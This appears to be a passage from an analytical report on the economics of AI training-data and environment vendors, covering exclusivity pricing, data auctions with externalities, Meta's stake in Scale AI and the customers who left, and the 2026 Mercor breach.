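If adapting the 1,000 tasks costs $100,000 per buyer, a is 0.2, and the break-even rises from four or five buyers to between 4.75 and 6. After adaptation costs, the vendor would keep $2.0 million from five ordinary buyers, or $1.9 million to $2.4 million from one exclusive buyer.

Risk also favours exclusivity. If each of the 1,000 tasks takes ten hours of a $150-an-hour expert's time, the vendor spends $1.5 million before it sells anything and needs three ordinary buyers at $500 a task to recover it. An ordinary price this far below cost is consistent with Mercor's accounts. With a 33% gross margin, Mercor charges about 1.5 times what its work costs. If most of that work is exclusive, an ordinary price four to five times lower would be about a third of the cost. A vendor of shared data would then need about three buyers to break even, so a small startup might well prefer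 one exclusive order, agreed in advance, to the hope of six sales.

### Exclusivity for a limited time

Developers may not need to keep tasks from rivals permanently, because tasks lose value as models improve. Once models have a skill, andersonbcdefg argues, the value of the data that teaches it falls towards zero, since the models themselves can produce cheap substitutes. A developer might also discard a task once models reach a 70% pass rate on it. The simulated software stays useful for longer than the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a website copy as a one-time purchase that a developer reuses for later models.

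Barber and Denain give no prices for exclusivity that expires, but an invented example can give a rough estimate. Suppose five developers want the 1,000 tasks today, and the amount each would pay for an ordinary licence falls by 10% a month. The vendor could collect $2.5 million by selling to all five now. If it gives the first buyer a head start, it can still sell to the other four afterwards, but at a lower price.

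| Length of exclusivity | Revenue from the other four afterwards | Least the vendor should accept from the first buyer | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $1.06 million | $1.44 million | 2.9 |
| Twelve months | $0.56 million | $1.94 million | 3.9 |
| For good | None | $2.5 million | 5 |

The tasks lose 72% of their value within a year, so a year of exclusivity gives the first buyer most of the benefit of permanent exclusivity for 23% less. Later buyers would probably be developers, in China or elsewhere, whose models are far enough behind that the tasks are still hard for them. The first buyer would mind these sales least.

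### How terms changed in 2026

Kourabi and Patel wrote that, at the start of the year, most specialist startups kept their environments closed and sold them under exclusive contracts. Anthropic was often a new company's first customer, offered it an exclusive contract and sometimes advised it on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel believed that Anthropic worked with more than a dozen such vendors and wanted many vendors to compete so that prices would fall. They thought OpenAI bought from fewer vendors but spent more in total.

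An account by seanzcai from about the same time suggests how Anthropic could want both exclusive contracts and a commodity market. According to the account, Anthropic presses for exclusivity when a vendor develops a new format of environment, and otherwise mostly buys raw data. That makes sense for a developer that will pay for a lead and wants everything else cheap. Both accounts rest on industry contacts, and neither names a contract.

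By the middle of the year, Mercor was promoting shared data. Foody said the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets it sells to several customers. He said newer developers tend to choose these because it makes no sense for ten of them to each build the same thing. He also called custom data "a giant portion of our business" and said Mercor assigns separate, fully exclusive teams to its most important customers. So the market seems to have split, with leading developers buying exclusive data and newer ones buying shared data.

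硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade report from November, contains a similar account from Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor. He said some datasets are designed jointly with one developer for its sole use, while others go to several buyers, whose orders together cover the cost of experts, software and checking. The report also gives a reason for vendors to look for more buyers. A developer that buys 100,000 records may rewrite them into 300,000 and is unlikely to pay for the same material again, so a vendor that has delivered data on one branch of law must move on to another or find a different customer for the first.

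The same report lists exclusive buyouts among the industry's rumoured grey practices, alongside buying test questions to climb leaderboards. These rumours do not confirm the four-to-five figure, but they suggest that firms outside the United States also pay to shut out competitors.

Free environments became more plentiful too. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) opened a public collection that August, and the company has since put together about 365,000 free tasks from 23 sets, including some 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in search and 28,600 in command-line use. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) presents an environment in which one AI agent invents new tasks in a game against another, so the collection of tasks grows and gets harder.

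This should lower the price of exclusivity for routine programming tasks, but it matters less in law or finance. Hall explains that software is unusual because programmers already record their work in a form that a machine can replay: the code before the change, the request for the change, and the tests the change had to pass. Even so, little of the record is usable. SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, drew on about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 programs and kept 2,294 tasks. OpenAI then hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of those, and they flagged more than two thirds for removal. It published 500 tasks as verified, but a later audit found that about a sixth of them were broken. Hall concludes that making such tasks is closer to manufacturing than to sorting what already exists, which is why the free supply remains limited.

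### Building in-house

A developer that builds its own environments gets exclusivity without paying a vendor's premium or margin. It also keeps its training priorities private and, in fields such as AI research, already employs the best experts. Kourabi and Patel reported in January that OpenAI was assembling its own human-data team to rely less on vendors, and that xAI had hired people for this work from the start. Google also owns Docs, Sheets and Drive, so it doesn't have to copy them.

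Customers that do the work themselves avoid paying Mercor's margin, and that saving is growing. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and that the company expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030. Mercor is counting on getting much of its future revenue from other kinds of company, which are less likely to be able to do the work themselves.

In-house teams also limit what a vendor can charge for exclusivity. In the example above, the exclusive price is $2,000 to $2,500 a task, and a developer that hired the same experts would pay them $1,500. The developer saves money if it can recruit and manage the experts and check their work for less than the remaining $500 to $1,000. Doing so is difficult. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy but that managing them and controlling quality was the hard part. Another said that the large vendors were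 valuable because "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer can hire. Foody, who has a commercial interest in the argument, also says that vendors benefit from economies of scale.

Vendors that risk losing customers to in-house teams may work harder to keep orders, but they may also invest less in quality. Better checking tools take years to pay for themselves, and a vendor that expects its customer to leave soon may never recover the cost. The Information reported that these startups seem to lack any lasting advantage over competitors, and seanzcai describes engineers at data vendors who build one-off environments for quick revenue when they should be building systems to check quality. In his account, some large vendors write unrealistic tests, sell data that raises scores on them, and make the tests harder when models already do well, which works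 on buyers who don't know the field. He offers vendors help with data quality, so he has a reason to stress the problem.

Flawed tasks waste compute as well as the purchase price. If a sixth of the 1,000 tasks were broken, as in the verified set, a developer that spends $2,400 of compute on each task, as Mechanize estimates, would waste up to $400,000. Mercor's own training run cost only about $280 a task, which would reduce the waste to about $46,000. If the vendor could repair the tasks for $150,000, a single exclusive buyer should be willing to pay for the repair at the higher compute cost but not at the lower one. Even at the lower cost, five buyers would together save about $230,000, so sharing data can justify checks that no single customer would fund.

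The vendor will do those repairs only if buyers can tell the difference and pay for it, as some are starting to do. According to 硅星人, Chinese developers now calculate the return on their data purchases and run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset and comparing the results. Some have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be messy.

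## Auctions and fees that charge a buyer for the harm to its rivals

A vendor that sells data exclusively has to guess what a developer would pay to keep it from rivals, and developers have little reason to reveal that amount. Economists have designed an auction in which a firm can pay to block a rival's purchase, and a fee that a marketplace could add to a posted price for the harm a purchase does to other buyers, but neither has been used in practice.

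### Bidding for accuracy

*Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2020) starts by simplifying the bids. If a vendor has ten datasets, a buyer could end up with any of 1,024 combinations, and the value of each depends on what its rivals get. With two buyers, there are about a million possible outcomes.

The model replaces the combinations with one number, x, which measures how much the data improves the accuracy of a buyer's model. It runs from 0 (no data) to 1 (everything the vendor has), and more data never lowers it. Firm i's payoff before it pays anything is

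v_i · x_i − (the sum, over every rival j, of h_ij · x_j),

where v_i is what all the data is worth to firm i, and h_ij is the harm firm i suffers if rival j has all of it. Each firm's bid then needs only one value and one harm per rival.

The formula is exact for two firms that compete on quality at fixed prices, if customers' tastes follow a particular pattern. When firms compete on quantity, it is a good approximation for small improvements. It is probably less reliable if developers cut prices as their models become more alike.

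It also assumes that the data is worth the same to a firm whether or not its rival has it. In the earlier earnings figures, this means that W − N equals B − L, which isn't true in either the mild or the fierce case of Red and Green. Under this formula, as in the equal-margin example from Bonatti and colleagues, exclusive sales therefore arise only when the firms differ.

### One auction, two rules

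Now suppose that Red and Green differ. Each firm's value for the data is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $20 million, and only that firm knows it. Everyone knows that Green loses $4 million if Red gets the data and that Red loses $8 million if Green gets it. Red's value turns out to be $15 million and Green's $10 million.

A vendor maximizes the firms' combined payoff by supplying each firm whose value for the data is at least the total harm it would do to rivals. Red's value must be at least 4 and Green's at least 8, and both are high enough, so both get the data. Each pays for the loss its presence causes the other, which is 4 for Red and 8 for Green. This is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. If Green's value had been 6, it would not have received the data, because supplying it would have harmed Red by 8. Red would then have paid an extra 6 for the value Green lost.

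A vendor that wants revenue sets higher thresholds, for the same reason that a shop with no competitors charges more than cost. With values spread evenly from 0 to 20, the revenue-maximising threshold is

(20 + total harm to rivals) / 2,

which is 12 for Red and 14 for Green. Red gets the data and Green doesn't. Red pays 12 for its own copy and another 8 because Green goes without.

| $ million | Welfare rule | Revenue rule |
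|---|---|---|
| Threshold for Red / Green | 4 / 8 | 12 / 14 |
| Who gets the data | Both | Red |
| Red pays | 4 | 20 |
| Green pays | 8 | 0 |
| Red's result after paying | 3 | −5 |
| Green's result after paying | −2 | −4 |
| Vendor's revenue | 12 | 20 |

Red pays $20 million for data that is worth $15 million to it, because the vendor has announced that if any firm stays out, all the others will get the data. If Red stayed out, it would lose $8 million. If both firms had valued the data at $10 million, neither would have reached its threshold, and the vendor would have sold no data but still collected $8 million from Red and $4 million from Green. These payments are much like those in the nuclear-weapons model, except that every buyer could have had the data.

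### Why rivalry raises the vendor's revenue

Averaged over all the values the firms might have, the vendor would earn 10 in total if the firms did no harm to each other, charging each of them 10 and selling to each half the time. With the harms, it sells less often, to Red 40% of the time and to Green 30%, but earns 17 on average.

The firms that get the data pay an average of 9 for it, and the other 8 comes from what firms pay for a rival not to get it. If the vendor could charge only the firms it supplied, the harm they do each other would lower its revenue from 10 to 9. The vendor therefore gains from rivalry only because it can threaten to supply a firm's rivals.

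This leaves the firms worse off than if nobody had made the dataset. On average, their combined payoff from the data is 7.5 before payment and they pay 17, for a net loss of 9.5. Under the welfare rule, they gain 10 and pay 10, so they break even.

### All of the data or none

Each firm has a single threshold, above which it gets all the data and below which it gets none. In the formula, half the accuracy brings half the gain and half the harm to rivals, so if supplying a firm with some of the data is worthwhile, supplying all of it is too.

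This makes the auction easier to run because the vendor doesn't need to know what model a buyer trains or how quickly its accuracy improves. The vendor can find the thresholds by trying different prices and seeing who accepts. Agarwal and colleagues add that if harm depended on how similar the buyers' predictions were, the vendor would go back to selling different versions to different firms.

Huang and colleagues study a vendor with a single buyer, which also does best to sell only the complete dataset. In their example, giving up tailored versions lowers its revenue only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.30.

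### When only the firms know the harm

Red knows better than the vendor how much it would be harmed if Green improved. If the vendor asked, Red would exaggerate to block a sale to Green. The auction prevents this by charging Red an amount equal to the smallest harm it could have reported and still blocked the sale.

Suppose the harm to Red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only Red knows it. Green's threshold is then 10 plus the harm Red reports. If Green's value is 15 and Red reports 8, the threshold is 18, and Green gets nothing. Red pays 5, because any report above 5 would have kept Green from buying. If Red's actual harm were only 3, exaggerating would mean paying 5 to avoid a loss of 3.

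This rule earns the most only among auctions in which the decision to supply Green depends solely on Green's value and the harm Green would do. Agarwal and colleagues prove that finding the best among all auctions is at least as hard as finding the best way to sell several different goods to one customer, a notoriously difficult problem. An earlier version of their paper claimed a general solution, but they withdrew that claim.

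In other markets, a firm may know more about the harm it would do to rivals than about the harm it would suffer. For example, only Green might know how heavily it will advertise its improved model. Green gains nothing by revealing this, so the vendor ignores what firms say about the harm they would do and uses the average harm it expects.

Even so, a high bid can reveal that a firm would do more harm, if firms that gain more also harm their rivals more. When values are spread evenly from zero and harm is proportional to value, the auction stops working once a firm's total harm to its rivals exceeds twice its own gain. With five developers, that means harming each of the other four by more than half the gain. This is probably rare where a developer's gain consists mostly of customers won from rivals, because the gain and the total harm should then be roughly equal.

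### A fee on top of a posted price

Most data sellers don't hold auctions. Hossain and Chen, in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, therefore assume that several vendors post fixed prices and that buyers all choose at the same time. Buyer i's payoff is

g_i(S_i) − (the sum, over every rival j, of e_ij(S_j)),

where S_i is the set of vendors it buys from, g_i is what it gains after paying them, and e_ij is the harm that rival j's purchases do to it.

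A buyer can't change what its rivals buy, so it picks whatever gives it the largest net gain. The result is stable but can be wasteful. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example posts a price of 5. Red's net gain from buying is 10 and Green's is 5, so both buy. After subtracting the harm from the other's purchase, Red has 2 and Green has 1. If only Red had bought, they would have had 6 between them instead of 3.

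Hossain and Chen propose that the marketplace charge each buyer

α × (the harm its purchases do to others − the harm others' purchases do to it),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the marketplace sets. The marketplace keeps nothing, since whatever one buyer pays, others receive. At α = 0.75, buying costs Green an extra 6, more than its net gain of 5, so Green doesn't buy. Red does, and pays Green 3.

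| $ million | No fee | Fee with α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys | Red and Green | Red |
| Red's result | 2 | 7 |
| Green's result | 1 | −1 |
| Red and Green together | 3 | 6 |
| Vendor's revenue | 10 | 5 |

In the last row, the fee raises the buyers' total by 3 but costs the vendor 5, so the three firms together are 2 worse off. Green valued the data at 10 and its purchase did harm of 8, so the auction's welfare rule would have given Green the data. Hossain and Chen's measure of welfare counts only the buyers, so it treats the price as a loss rather than a transfer to the vendor.

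Their guarantee applies to the buyers' total. If the most any buyer can gain is 1, and the most harm it can do to all its rivals together is also 1, then n buyers fall short of their best possible total by at most

n(1 − α) + an allowance for errors in the predicted harms.

Without a fee, the shortfall can be as large as n, so the buyers can lose everything they might have gained. With a fee at α = 1 and accurate predictions, there is no shortfall. With five buyers and α = 0.6, the shortfall can be as large as 2.

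A partial fee can fail completely. Suppose each buyer can gain 0.39 from one harmless dataset, or 1 by also buying a second that harms the buyer's rivals by 1 in total. A fee of 60% of that harm (α = 0.6) leaves a gain of 0.4 from buying both, so everyone buys both, and the harm they do each other cancels their gains.

α should be below 1 because a large fee based on a wrong prediction does damage itself. Hossain and Chen simulated a marketplace modelled on Amazon's, with 177 sellers in ten categories and 57 buyers. Setting α to 0.6 captured most of the improvement while limiting the harm from poor predictions. They drew the gains and harms at random because no public dataset contains real ones, so the simulation checks the theory's arithmetic but not its fit to a real market.

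### When no choice is stable

The harm a purchase does to a rival can also depend on which data the rival holds. Suppose a leading developer and a follower each choose between a set of tax tasks and a set of legal tasks, and either set is worth 1. The leader loses 1 if the follower has the same tasks, because its model no longer stands out, and the follower loses 1 if they have different tasks, because its model lacks something the leader's has. Whichever sets they choose, one of the two firms would gain by switching to the other set.

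With a fee at α = ½, each firm pays half the harm it does and gets back half the harm it suffers. Both end up with ½ whatever they choose, so neither has a reason to keep switching. Hossain and Chen prove that with accurate predictions, a fee at ½ always produces at least one stable outcome, in which the buyers' total is at most n/2 below the best possible. With other values of α, the outcome may be only roughly stable.

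Even when a stable outcome exists without a fee, it can leave buyers with almost no gain. In one example, every buyer chooses the same dataset and gains almost nothing, although nearly all of them would have kept almost their full gain if everyone had chosen a different one.

### When buyers learn by buying

So far the buyers have known what each dataset is worth to them. Hossain and Chen also consider buyers who learn a dataset's value only by trying it, as a firm might with a subscription to weather or foot-traffic data. With ten vendors there are 1,024 possible combinations, too many to try.

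In their method, a buyer tries one combination of vendors and assumes that combinations differing by only a vendor or two are worth about the same. The buyer explores further only where the results look good. If combinations get steadily worse the more they differ from the best one, the part of the learning cost that depends on the number of combinations grows like 2^(0.58k) for k vendors, instead of 2^k. For ten vendors, that is about 56 instead of 1,024. If similar combinations have unrelated values, the method is no better than a standard one.

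The fee still works while buyers learn. In each round, the buyers' total falls short by at most 2n(1 − α), plus their loss from learning and an allowance for wrong predictions. Since the loss from learning per round shrinks over time, the marketplace can start with a low fee while buyers are still experimenting and raise it later.

This fits subscriptions better than training data for language models. A developer rarely buys the same tasks twice, so from each purchase it learns mostly which vendors do good work.

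### Would either scheme work for developers?

None of the marketplaces these papers describe charges buyers for harm to rivals. Agarwal and colleagues mention Xignite, which sells financial data, and Terbine, which sells sensor data. As far as they know, such marketplaces offer menus of prices or subscriptions. *Strategy-Proof Data Auctions with Negative Externalities*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, had already studied data auctions in which buyers harm one another, but Zhang and colleagues still list externality among the open problems of data markets. The closest existing arrangement is probably the premium buyers pay for exclusive environments, but the vendor keeps that premium.

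Setting the fee requires knowing how much each purchase harms the buyer's rivals. To estimate its loss if OpenAI bought 5,000 insurance tasks, Anthropic would have to predict how much OpenAI's model would improve, how many customers would switch, and how prices would respond. The fee also refunds part of the harm a buyer suffers, which gives every buyer a reason to exaggerate that harm. Hossain and Chen leave open how to get buyers to report it honestly. In *Too Much Data*, Malekian (2023) finds that a corrective tax works in a related market, where one person's data reveals facts about another, but only if the authority setting the tax knows exactly how people's data are related and how much they value their privacy.

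The auction gets developers to report harm honestly, but an honest bid would reveal to the vendor which rival a developer fears most and in what field. Developers already build environments in-house partly to keep that kind of information to themselves.

Someone also has to collect the fee, but developers mostly buy data by private contract. In the example with the posted price, Green and the vendor would both gain from a private sale. The vendor would earn another 5, and Green, still receiving 3 from Red, would go from −1 to 4. Red would go from 7 to −1 and might never learn why. A marketplace could enforce the fee only if it were the sole place to buy the data.

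The auction has a similar problem because it assumes a single vendor. Paying to block a sale, like paying for an exclusive licence, is worth little if the rival can buy equivalent data elsewhere. Competition authorities would also probably scrutinize an auction in which firms pay to keep data from their rivals.

Both schemes leave out benefits to other firms. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that banks may all gain from sharing data on fraud, and hospitals from sharing patient data. Among AI developers, cost spreading and distillation also benefit rivals, so a marketplace that counted only the harm would charge too much.

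The more serious omission is the effect on users. When Green gets the data, Red loses 8, and much of that is revenue from customers who now prefer Green's model. A new bakery harms the one across the road in the same way, and nobody thinks it should pay for the customers it wins. The fee in the example leaves the three firms 2 worse off in total, and users also lose the improvement to Green's model.

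*Audited Auctions* (2026), a paper on online advertising, describes how a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction that counts only what bidders report can award space to an advertiser of scam medicines, with no limit on the harm to everyone else. Those outside a training-data auction are more likely to gain from a sale, so an auction that ignores them will probably sell too little rather than too much.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

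Hossain and Chen take prices as given, whereas *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) lets several sellers set them while buyers decide how many records to take from each. For ordinary goods, under simple assumptions about buyers, no seller wants to change a price that matches supply to demand. This result does not hold for data, because data is non-rival, so data vendors' prices may not settle where a textbook model predicts.

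*The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) also has buyers bid for accuracy, in a marketplace that sets a minimum price. The marketplace can earn that price multiplied by the number of buyers who bid at least that much. If three buyers bid 10, 8 and 3, a minimum of 8 brings in 16, more than a minimum of 10 or 3 would.

Research on firms that swap data has also begun to account for harm to competitors. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) criticises earlier models for assuming that a swap does not affect firms outside it. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026), each firm's profit depends on the precision of every firm's model.

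Other papers study a seller that competes with its own customer, as a developer would if it sold environments it had built for itself. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025) analyzes how much such a seller should reveal when a better-informed buyer will take some of its profit. In *Data as Commodity* (2025), the price depends on how much the seller expects to lose by giving up exclusivity and how much accuracy the buyer gains. Under some conditions, the seller gains even by giving the data away.

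A seller that competes with the buyer already has a reason to count the harm to itself. If Red owned the data, it would sell Green a copy for anything above 8, and Green would pay up to 10. They could agree on 9 without a marketplace, a fee or a sealed bid. A third developer would still lose customers to Green's better model and get none of the money.

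## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the customers who left

In June 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, a training-data vendor that several competing AI developers also used. Within days Google, Scale's largest customer, was planning to move its work to other vendors. People close to the matter said the competitors feared what Meta might learn from their orders.

### The deal

Alexandr Wang started Scale in 2016. By 2024 the company had revenue of $870 million, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Most of that revenue came from developers of generative models, who paid for access to a network of contractors that included historians and scientists with doctorates. An expert annotation could cost up to $100. Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and planned to spend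 about $200 million in 2025.

Meta announced the deal on 12 June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in non-voting shares, valuing the company at about $29 billion. At the previous valuation of about $14 billion, the same stake would have cost just under $7 billion. Some of the difference presumably paid for Wang, who left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" group. Meta was trying to catch up after its Llama 4 models disappointed in April. Wang took roughly ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), and kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale said the agreement would "substantially expand" its commercial relationship with Meta (Fortune, 2025).

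### Who left, and what they said

| Customer | Work with Scale before the deal | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $150 million in 2024, about $200 million planned for 2025 | Sought to move all its key contracts |
| OpenAI | A small fraction of its data work | Phased Scale out |
| Microsoft | Amount unknown | Backed away |
| xAI | Amount unknown | Looked for a way out |
| Meta | Amount unknown | Planned to buy more |

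The departing customers said almost nothing in public. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters, and xAI didn't reply. The day after the announcement, OpenAI's finance chief said on the record that OpenAI would keep using Scale as one of its many vendors. Six days later, Metz (2025) reported the opposite in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. The accounts of the customers' motives therefore come from unnamed people, five of whom told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans.

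Google's response is the best evidence that the deal itself drove customers away. Google had been adding other vendors for more than a year, so it would probably have given Scale a smaller share of its work anyway. But in the week of the deal, it switched from spreading its orders to leaving Scale altogether, and it held talks with several of Scale's rivals. OpenAI's pullback is much weaker evidence, because Reuters' sources said OpenAI had decided on it several months earlier.

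### What an order tells a competitor

An order can reveal a developer's plans and standards as well as a weak spot in its model. Suppose Google ordered 20,000 expert answers about drug interactions, in Japanese, for delivery by September. Anyone who saw the order would know that Gemini was poor at this and roughly when Google meant to fix it. The rubric that came with the order would show what Google considers a good answer, and a competitor could use it without seeing the answers. Reuters reported that customers also often shared prototype products with Scale, because its workers were labelling data for them.

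Meta could respond by ordering similar data, releasing its own model sooner, or no longer competing with Google in that area and spending the money on something else. It would normally learn about the improvement only when Google released the new model. If Google released it in December and Meta saw the order in June, Meta would have six extra months to respond, and Google would lose much of the lead it had paid for.

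Meta's lack of voting rights matters little here, because a part-owner can learn things without voting. Wang had run Scale until that week, and a chief executive whose main business depends on a few customers knows a lot about what they want. Even if he never repeated any of it, he could hardly forget it when deciding what Meta should work on.

This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly, and only new orders would have kept it current. But the customers whose orders were most informative had the most reason to leave, so a publicly announced stake in a shared vendor is a poor way to spy on competitors. The stake probably also made Scale less useful to Meta, because a vendor picks up skills from every developer it works for, and Scale could now expect to learn from fewer.

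A competitor that stayed would also have been paying Meta through its stake in Scale. If Scale kept a tenth of a $200 million annual order as profit, Meta's share would be worth about $10 million a year. That amount is trivial for either company, so competitors were probably more worried about leakage.

No published study measures whether the deal made any model better or worse. Google's departure shows that the company took the risk seriously, but not that Meta learned anything or that changing vendors hurt Gemini.

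### Why this wasn't foreclosure

When a firm buys into its rivals' supplier, competition lawyers often worry instead about foreclosure, where the supplier then refuses to serve the rivals, charges them more, or serves them worse. For example, a brewer that bought the only bottle factory in the region could refuse to sell bottles to other brewers.

Scale's customers left while the company was trying to keep them. This fits leakage and not foreclosure, because customers can protect themselves against leakage by leaving the vendor, whereas under foreclosure losing the vendor is the harm.

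Foreclosure would also have achieved very little. Google could turn to several other vendors, and two of Reuters' sources said Google's contracts allowed a quick exit. Replacing Scale would have taken a few weeks. Meta would have borne part of the lost profit. If Scale earned the same 33% gross margin as Mercor, refusing a $200 million order would have cost Scale $66 million in gross profit, and Meta's 49% share of that is about $32 million.

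Worse service is harder to rule out, because Scale could have quietly put its best experts on Meta's growing orders and assigned the rest to other customers. Nobody in the Reuters report complained of this, but customers that left within weeks would have had little time to notice. Foreclosure would be a more serious threat if a developer bought a vendor whose data nobody else could make.

### Scale and its rivals afterwards

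About a month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to the news digest OODA Loop, citing Bloomberg. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff that the data-labelling business had hired too many people too quickly. The digest doesn't mention lost customers, though Scale would have had little reason to bring them up while trying to keep the rest. A year later, Droege told Forbes more bluntly that "our founder went to another lab to help them."

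Scale told Forbes that its revenue still grew in 2025, to just under $1 billion from $870 million. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reports that Scale signed more than half of that year's contracts in a single quarter.

If Google spent half of its planned $200 million before leaving, the other customers' spending must have risen by about a quarter, from $720 million to nearly $900 million. The total doesn't show how much of the increase came from Meta. Some of it probably came from large companies and government agencies, for which Droege was building AI applications. These customers have less to fear from Meta because they aren't trying to build a better model than Meta's.

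Growth of less than 15% was slow for this industry. Mercor, for example, took in more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Scale's target for all of 2026 is a little over $1 billion, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026).

The public figures do not show how much of the difference came from customers who left Scale, because they do not separate those customers from new demand. Scale's rivals did credit the customers it lost. Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Labelbox, another vendor, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both were promoting their companies in the week of the deal. Handshake did grow quickly later, but so did the whole market.

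The evidence that Surge AI benefited is weaker. *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, from the investment-research firm Sacra, names Surge among the vendors that gained but gives no amount. It also puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $1.5 billion, far above Scale's own figure. Surge's annual revenue had already passed $1 billion by mid-2025, when Google had barely begun to move its orders.

Scale has since moved further from its original business. In July 2026 it hired Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive. *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months. In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which serves developers, but said it was still investing in that work.

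Some developers may have stayed or returned. Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the customers of the frontier data team, though these may be past customers. When it announced deSouza's appointment, Scale AI (2026) said that its data supports "many of the major frontier labs" but didn't name them. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news brief from December, names four customers, of which only Meta is a large AI developer: the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the US defence department and Meta.

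### The breach at Mercor

Developers that moved from Scale to Mercor no longer used a vendor partly owned by a competitor, but they still shared a vendor with one another. Hackers demonstrated the risk of this in March 2026.

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP hid code in it that collected passwords and other credentials. Programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so the code could spread widely even though it was removed within hours. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages and videos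 of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Much less is certain about what the hackers took from developers. On 2 April, Nolan described the exposure of customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the exposure as fact, but an AI system wrote the summary from press coverage. By 22 April, the contractors had filed at least seven class actions alleging that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers, according to Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*.

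Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). By July Mercor had lost Meta but still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Leaving may have been easier for Meta because it owned almost half of another vendor. Even so, by June Meta was drafting its own engineers to label data, which made many of them furious (Stan, 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*).

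A break-in at Mercor can expose the secrets of several competing developers at once, however good their own security is. Each developer that sends sensitive work to Mercor makes it a more attractive target, which raises the risk for the others, an externality that has nothing to do with model quality. The developer's business also brings in revenue that could pay for better security, so the net effect on risk could go either way.

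Stolen data can also end up with a competitor. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million for non-exclusive use. That is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, which is more than $1.5 million. Thieves can resell data as often as a vendor can, and they have no production costs to recover.

Established American developers would take a large legal risk by buying it. The most likely buyers are firms beyond the reach of American courts, or small ones with little to lose. If every large customer lost secrets of similar value, their lead over everyone else would shrink more than their positions relative to one another would change, and a developer that had never used Mercor would gain the most.

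### What vendors promise

On 18 June 2025, six days after the deal, Scale tried to reassure its customers. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information. Scale would keep each customer's data isolated, and Meta would remain a customer under the same restrictions as any other. Wang would take no part in daily management and would recuse himself from decisions where he had a conflict of interest. The post also listed security certifications and regular tests by outside firms.

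These measures protect files better than knowledge. Isolation stops a Meta employee from opening Google's rubrics, but it doesn't affect what Wang and the others who left already knew. Certifications mostly show that a company controls access to its systems, but customers were worried about someone who had legitimate access. Customers also can't easily tell whether a director has kept their information confidential, or whether a vendor has secretly resold an exclusive dataset.

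The promise about Wang looks weaker now than it did in 2025, when the post compared him to any outside director. By July 2026 he was both chairman of Scale's board and Meta's chief AI officer. If he steps out whenever the board discusses one of Meta's competitors, he must miss much of its discussion of the data business.

Customers had reason to leave even if they thought Scale was probably telling the truth, because switching vendors cost little compared with a leak. Suppose changing vendors would cost Google $10 million and a serious leak would cost it $500 million. Google should then leave if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 2%. To keep Google, Scale would have to persuade it that the risk was close to zero, while a competing vendor would only have to point out that Meta had no stake in it.

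Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, told Reuters that "neutrality is no longer optional, it's essential". Turing competes with Scale for customers, but he had a point. If no developer owns part of a vendor, none of the vendor's owners gains when one customer's secrets reach another, and customers can see this without having to trust anyone's discretion.

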